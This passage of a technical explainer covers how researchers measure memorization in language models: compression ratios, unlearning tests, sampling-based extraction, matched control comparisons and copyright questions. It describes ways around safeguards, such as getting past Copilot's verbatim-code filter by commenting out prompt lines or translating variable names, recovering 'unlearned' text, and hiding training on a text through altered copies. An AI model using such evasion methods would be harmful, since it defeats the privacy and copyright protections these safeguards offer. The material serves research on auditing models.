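The main tests used Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried 100 random token sequences and a set of sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. None of these had a compression ratio above 1. For the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, 47% of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1, and the average ratio was 1.17. Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations. Some Wikipedia sentences from the training data also compressed, typically those in a form that is common online, such as a sentence describing a building as a historic apartment building in Indianapolis.

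The random sequences are a weak check because almost none of them could be compressed, whatever the model has memorized. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 50,000 times as many sequences of a given length as there are shorter prompts. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so at most about one random sequence in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1. The news sentences are a more informative control because they are ordinary English.

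A further test used ChatGPT's paraphrases of the famous quotations. Their average ratio was 0.68, and 11% had a ratio above 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the ratio measures memorization of exact wording. The 11% are harder to explain if only training text compresses, although some paraphrases may be close to the originals or appear in the training data themselves.

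### Text that a model was supposed to forget

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen training texts without retraining the model from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues imitated unlearning in the simplest way, by instructing Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations. The model then refused, even with a prompt that had previously produced one, but a new search found other tokens that produced the quotation again. Over five quotations, the average compression ratio was above 4.7 both with and without the instruction. These ratios are not comparable with the Pythia results because they count only the tokens that the search added, not the fixed request for a famous quotation. The instruction had not changed the model's parameters, so the compression test correctly showed that the quotation was still memorized, whereas a completion test would have suggested that it was gone.

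The next experiment did change the parameters. The team trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then reversed the training on 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could not complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1.

Some of that share may not be memorization. Cooper and colleagues point out that Schwarzschild and colleagues ran their controls only on Pythia, so nobody knows how often Phi-1.5 would compress similar answers it had never seen. The invented authors also have more in common than their creators intended. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on questions about some of these authors and found that it got better at answering questions about the others.

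The evidence is stronger for Harry Potter, because several tests agree. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich reported in 2023 that they could make a Llama 2 chat model forget the books. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the altered model still answered questions about the books correctly in Russian and gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Prompts that pushed the model to answer but contained no information about the answer drew out 57% of the correct responses before unlearning and 50% after. Nearly as much Harry Potter text had a compression ratio above 1 after unlearning as before.

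Feng and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the original ACR paper, later adapted the ratio to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model with two versions modified by different unlearning methods. When the model only had to choose the letter of the right answer, both methods slightly reduced the number of successes. When it had to write the answer out, one method tended to reduce successes and the other to increase them. The form of the question can therefore change whether unlearning appears to have worked. Feng and colleagues recommend treating a text that still counts as memorized after unlearning as proof that the unlearning failed, but drawing no conclusion if the text no longer counts as memorized.

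In the same paper, Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token optimized prompt can carry about 1,500 bits. One such prompt had seemed to recover answers from a model, but supplying those answers takes only about 1,430 bits, so the prompt itself might have contained the information. This is a reason for caution about positive results. ACR prompts are usually much shorter than 100 tokens, but their targets are also shorter.

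### High ratios without memorization

Schwarzschild and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chat model will answer "count from 1 to 1000" with the whole list. The list has at least a thousand tokens and the prompt about ten, so the ratio is around 100 or higher. They call such prompts a gray area and set them aside because their main interest is creative work. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that the ratio cannot distinguish memorization from other abilities, such as calculating $2^{100}$ or repeating the word "cat" a thousand times. Limiting the measure to creative works excludes these examples but not the predictable sentences in novels.

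Cooper and colleagues looked for a case where the compression test fails on ordinary prose. They used Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. They found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. With the same model, the ratio was 1.21 for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

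The experiment used a weaker condition for success, however, requiring the target's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 instead of requiring greedy decoding to output the target. For the 23-token remark, this guarantees a total probability of only $0.9^{23}$, or about 9%. It does not guarantee that greedy decoding would produce the remark, so the experiment does not show that the remark passes the original test.

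The prompt for Brunson's remark also reused several words from the remark, which the definition allows. Cooper and colleagues suggest penalizing this by replacing $|x^*|$ with $|x^*|+\lambda o$, where $o$ is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. With $\lambda=1$, even one reused token would lower Brunson's ratio to $23/23=1$, which no longer exceeds the threshold. Gretzky's would stay at 1.21, because that prompt reuses no target tokens. Cooper and colleagues have not tested whether the penalty works in general.

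The condition was relaxed because of a fault in the released code. To decide whether a prompt works, the code gives the model the true text up to each point and checks that the next target token ranks first. In exact arithmetic this is equivalent to greedy decoding, but generating one token at a time leads to slightly different rounding. That difference can change the result because the search stops at the first match, so many prompts succeed by a tiny margin. In 16 runs by Cooper and colleagues, the code marked 11 prompts as successes that did not produce the target. Such errors can make a ratio too high, which a correct search never does. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the published figures contain this error.

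Together, these findings mean that a ratio above 1 does not prove memorization. Llama 2 may still have memorized Gretzky's line, which scored higher without any borrowed words. Estimating how often unseen text would score above 1 would take a matched comparison on many similar sentences, not just one remark.

A different objection concerns risk. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) points out that an ordinary user is more likely to type a long but typical prompt than a short and very unusual one. The short prompt counts as stronger evidence of memorization under the ratio, so a court can learn more from the ratio about what a model contains than about what its users are likely to see.

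### Later measures based on compression

Morris and colleagues kept the idea of compression but measured it in bits. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. They compare the model under test, $\hat\theta$, with a reference model $\theta$ that stands for general knowledge of the language. In their estimate, the unintended memorization of a text $x$ is the number of bits that the tested model saves:

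$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x)\approx\log_2\frac{\max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\,p(x\mid\theta)\}}{p(x\mid\theta)}$$

If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the tested model needs 20, the memorization score is 40 bits. If both models can calculate $2^{100}$, the score for its value is close to zero. Small GPT-style models trained on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

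Morris and colleagues also call prompting an inferior method of compression, because the prompts are often longer than the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a method that compressed all English well would not single out memorized text. Morris and colleagues instead isolate memorization by subtracting the compression that a reference model also achieves, so the score depends on the choice of reference. In their experiments on real text, they used references trained on more data, including everything the tested model had seen. A quotation scores near zero if the reference has also memorized it.

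*Llamazip* (2025) compares a model with a weakened version of itself, so it doesn't need a second model. It compresses a document once at full strength and once with less precise parameters and only 16 tokens of context. The two results differed more for documents from the training data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* that compressibility is an unreliable guide to memorization for single texts. For sets of texts, they found a linear relation between memorization scores and an estimate of entropy, which measures how unpredictable the texts are.

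*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) applies a compression ratio to sequences already classed as memorized, to compare how strongly different models have memorized them. It concludes that this strength differs between models and does not vary predictably with model size.

### Ratios for the four strings

The phone number is a difficult case because it is short. If it takes up ten tokens, it counts as memorized only if a prompt of nine or fewer tokens produces it. There are $10^{10}$ ten-digit numbers and about $10^{40}$ nine-token prompts, so a prompt could in principle produce the digits even if the model had not memorized them. A ratio above 1 would be convincing evidence of memorization only if the same search failed on made-up numbers.

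The famous quotation has a good chance of passing the compression test. Its thousands of copies do not reduce its score to near zero, as they would in a counterfactual experiment that removes only one document. A failure would be weak evidence that the model had not memorized the quotation, because about half of the famous quotations tested on Pythia-1.4B failed.

The sequence of numbers from 1 to 100 has a very high compression ratio in any model that can count when asked, so the ACR classifies it as memorized if it occurs in the training data. The measure in bits would give it a score near zero if the reference model can also count.

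Like the 2022 and 2023 definitions, this one excludes the sentence written after training because it is not training text. The compression test usually excludes such sentences too, since none of the later news sentences compressed on Pythia. Brunson's remark is the known exception, under the relaxed condition.

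## Near matches, false positives and lower bounds

The prefix test usually requires the model to reproduce a suffix exactly, using greedy decoding. Both requirements cause the test to miss memorized text. Loosening them finds more, but the extra matches can include text that the model predicts well without having memorized it, so researchers also need to measure false positives.

### Copies with small changes

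*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tests whether blocking exact copies keeps training data from leaking. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option that blocks suggestions if they match about 150 characters of public code. With the option on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake. But it wrote out the whole function as a comment when the researchers put a comment symbol in front of each line of the prompt. It also wrote the function with French variable names when they translated the names into French.

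GitHub had not published Copilot's training data or the details of its filter, so the team built its own filter for GPT-Neo. The filter makes the model choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in The Pile. The model still produced near copies, with a misspelled word, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". A developer who searched only for exact copies would wrongly conclude that the model no longer revealed its training data.

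Researchers often measure how close a near copy is by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Ippolito and colleagues instead used BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and counted a completion as memorized if it scored above 0.75. They found up to twice as much memorization this way as with exact matching. They chose the cutoff by looking at examples and warn that it can undercount memorization, or overcount it because a human reader might not regard every match as a copy. Templates can also cause overcounting. Two stock-option notices may differ only in a name and a date, so a model that has learned the template could closely match a notice that wasn't in its training data.

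For long passages the risk is much smaller. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, generated nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. The output was a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or in British and American usage, such as "mom" for "mum". The output would fail an exact-match test, although memorization is the only reasonable explanation for it. The same procedure produced no near copy of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data.

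### Copies that greedy decoding misses

Suppose a model gives every token in a suffix a probability near 1, except for one token that gets 0.4 while an incorrect token gets 0.5 at the same position. Greedy decoding picks the incorrect token, so the passage fails the prefix test. Sampling picks the correct token 40% of the time, and the rest of the suffix almost always follows, so about 40% of samples contain the exact suffix.

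Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. A passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if $n$ samples from its prefix have a probability of at least $p$ of including the exact suffix at least once. If a single sample succeeds with probability $p_z$, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$, so the condition is

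$$1-(1-p_z)^n\ge p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

For a suffix with probability $p_z = 0.01$, a 95% chance of generating it at least once takes 299 attempts, since $\log 0.05/\log 0.99\approx 298.1$. One run of the model over the true text gives the probability of each token in the suffix, and $p_z$ is the product of these probabilities, so no sampling is needed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in tokens over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right.

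Hayes and colleagues found a real case much like the first example. A Pythia model with 12 billion parameters ranked every correct token in a 50-token suffix first, except the 37th, which it ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token at that position and did not return to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the exact suffix with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

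Such cases are common enough to change the measured rates. On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of The Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding but a lower one with repeated sampling.

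Greedy decoding can also overstate what users see, because a suffix counts as extracted even if sampling would produce it only occasionally. If a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing in a set number of sampled attempts, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 attempts per passage to match the extraction rate measured with greedy decoding.

With enough attempts, a model might also produce an unseen suffix by luck. To check, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that Pythia had not seen. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of the suffixes had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% for the Enron emails. This suggests that luck explains few of the Enron matches, although the two email collections also differ in other ways that could affect the result.

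### The matched comparison, step by step

An experiment on training text alone cannot separate memorization from other ways of producing the text. In an extreme case, Cooper and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It reproduced 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones. Without the result on unseen passages, the 70.1% would look like massive extraction.

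Their remedy is a matched comparison, which they carried out on the base version of OLMo 2 32B as follows:

1. Select the passages to test. They drew 5,000 at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends.
2. Select unseen passages of the same kind and length as controls. They drew 5,000 from entries dated 2024.
3. Before scoring anything, choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.
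4. Give the model the 50-token prefix of each passage and compute the probability of the suffix, in the same way for both groups.
5. Rank the controls by this probability. For a rate of 0.1% and 5,000 controls, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score.
6. Count a tested passage as memorized only if it scores above the threshold. Otherwise, draw no conclusion about it.

The threshold works because an unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 5,001 scores. Its chance of beating the fifth-highest control is therefore at most 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. For $N$ controls and a chosen rate $\alpha$,

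$$\Pr[\text{an unseen passage passes}]\le\frac{K}{N+1}\le\alpha,\qquad K=\lfloor\alpha(N+1)\rfloor,$$

where $K$ is the rank of the control that sets the threshold. Statisticians call this a conformal test. It deals with the "repeat" prompt without banning it, because the prompt raises the scores of the controls as much as those of the training passages. The threshold rises with them, and no passage passes.

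### How much of a raw rate is false

Under greedy decoding a suffix either matches or does not, so the controls give a single false-positive level for each suffix length:

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be false positives, since the same test finds that much in text the model never saw. At 50 tokens, the false-positive level comes from a single control passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

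With probability scoring and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needs only about 0.000009. Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold and call the result the calibrated memorization rate. It was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token ones, so the shorter suffixes gave less evidence of memorization even though their raw greedy rate was ten times as high.

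The result depends heavily on the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 contained training text, since new Wikipedia entries sometimes reuse old material. Such contamination makes the test too cautious, and removing the twelve raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate. Badly matched controls can also make the test too lenient. If they are harder to predict than the training passages for reasons other than being absent from the training data, the threshold will be too low. Some texts have no close match. For example, a test of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories has to use other mysteries as controls, because there will be no new Holmes stories by him.

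### Completing text that was not in the training data

Two 2025 studies question whether a model's correct completion of a text shows that it was trained on that text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed 50-token test sequences from the training data and retrained the model. When they removed only exact copies, the model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they also removed every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, it completed about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the exact-copy experiment and found a completion rate above 60%.

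They then showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts, such as a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, replacing many tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case. After training on these copies, models could complete the original text, although no copy shared a long run of tokens with it. Searching the training data for such runs would wrongly suggest that the models had never seen the text.

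Morris and colleagues object more directly to treating output as proof of memorization. They trained small models on deduplicated web text, then gave them 32-token prefixes from the training data and from 10,000 unseen sequences. As the training set grew, the completion rate on training text fell until it nearly equaled the rate on unseen text. They conclude that in this situation all successful extraction comes from generalization, the ability to predict new text.

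Cooper and colleagues reply that both studies treat near-duplicates of training text as unseen. They count a passage as training text if it differs from a training passage by a few edits, because the model has seen its content. Liu and colleagues' evidence largely supports this reply. They took a few randomly chosen sequences that the new model could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one. The sequences left after the strictest filter tended to be patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which would count as predictable in a matched comparison.

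The reply is less conclusive against Morris and colleagues. They describe their deduplication as perfect, but the extra step they explain deals with sequences that become identical when cut to 64 tokens. Near-duplicates may have remained, which would raise the completion rate on "unseen" text and hide some memorization, but they may not explain the whole result. The experiment also compares training text with unseen text, which is the method Cooper and colleagues recommend. It showed almost no excess completion of training text in small models trained on deduplicated text, while the Wikipedia test showed some in a model with 32 billion parameters. Both results can be correct, and neither supports the general claim that extraction is unreliable evidence when the rate on unseen text has also been measured.

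### What the rates are lower bounds on

Studies often present a measured memorization rate as a lower bound. For example, Carlini, Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of The Pile. Whether such a rate is a valid lower bound depends on the quantity it is supposed to bound.

The prefix test can overestimate or underestimate how much training text a model stores. It misses text that the model produces only after a longer prompt, only in some samples or with small changes, but it also counts text that the model could predict without having memorized it. The measured rate is a safe lower bound only after these false positives are removed. For the 10-token Wikipedia suffixes, removing them lowers the rate from 7.54% to about 5.7%, assuming the controls are a good match.

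The same test may overestimate how much an outsider can extract, because the tester supplies training text that the outsider may not have. But its result is not a strict upper bound, because Nasr and colleagues could extract some sequences only with random prompts.

Storage and extraction can differ widely, as they do for Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues divided the novel into overlapping windows, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, following *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. As a control, they used a novel that Brown published in 2025, after the model was trained. They removed its quotations from older sources and set a probability threshold at the highest probability of any remaining suffix, rounded up to $10^{-21}$. Suffixes above this threshold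 cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

A probability as small as $10^{-21}$ can be evidence of memorization because it is the product of 50 token probabilities, whose geometric mean is about 0.38. No suffix in the control exceeded it. Evidence just above the threshold is still weak, because the comparison uses only one control book and, in this version, guarantees no false-positive rate. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, the figure falls to 55.6%. The same method gave 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and found almost no memorization of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder.

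Much of this text would never appear in practice. A user would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of producing a suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce 12.3% of the book verbatim with a probability of at least 95%, and at least 18.7% if up to five token edits are acceptable.

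Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a new definition. A text is *extractably memorized* if it passes two tests:

- its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison;
- a fixed procedure produces it within $n$ attempts with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure.

With $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, 12.3% of the novel is extractably memorized in the verbatim sense, and the rest of the 68.5% is memorized but not extractable. The definition leaves the choice of $n$ open. It also changes the meaning of "extractable" again. The 2023 definition concerned people without access to the training data, but here the prompts come from the book itself, so the 12.3% does not estimate what someone without that access could extract.

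### The four strings and their controls

Near matches are useless for the phone number, because changing one digit gives a different number. Repeated sampling works well. If the model gives the number a probability of 1%, greedy decoding will probably miss it, but 299 samples would probably include it, and a caller can check each candidate by dialing. The controls would be made-up numbers in similar documents. A model can only guess the digits of these made-up numbers, so the threshold should be low even though the string is short.

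The famous quotation probably meets both parts of the new definition, and allowing a few edits helps to detect a match if its thousands of copies vary in wording. Controls are harder to find because a sentence written after training cannot already be famous, so researchers have to use unseen sentences that are similar only in length and style.

For the numbers from 1 to 100, a suitable control would be a sequence the model is unlikely to have seen, such as the numbers from 48,301 to 48,400. A model that can count will continue both almost perfectly, so the threshold is close to 1 and the test does not classify the numbers from 1 to 100 as memorized. Unlike the earlier extraction tests, this test needs no separate filter for predictable text.

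A model can't have memorized a sentence written after it was trained, so such a sentence can serve as a control. But if the sentence repeats one from the training data with a single word changed, it counts as training text under a definition that allows near matches.

### Which measure a court might use

The gap between storage and extraction matters in copyright law because if a model contains a copy of a book, making or downloading the model may infringe copyright even if nobody generates the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), count a text as memorized if it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask only whether extracting the work is straightforward, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. In 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that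 the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have not yet confronted the question. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the broader test could cover much of the 68.5%. The narrower test would cover closer to the 12.3%, or less if a court did not regard 100,000 attempts at a single passage as straightforward.
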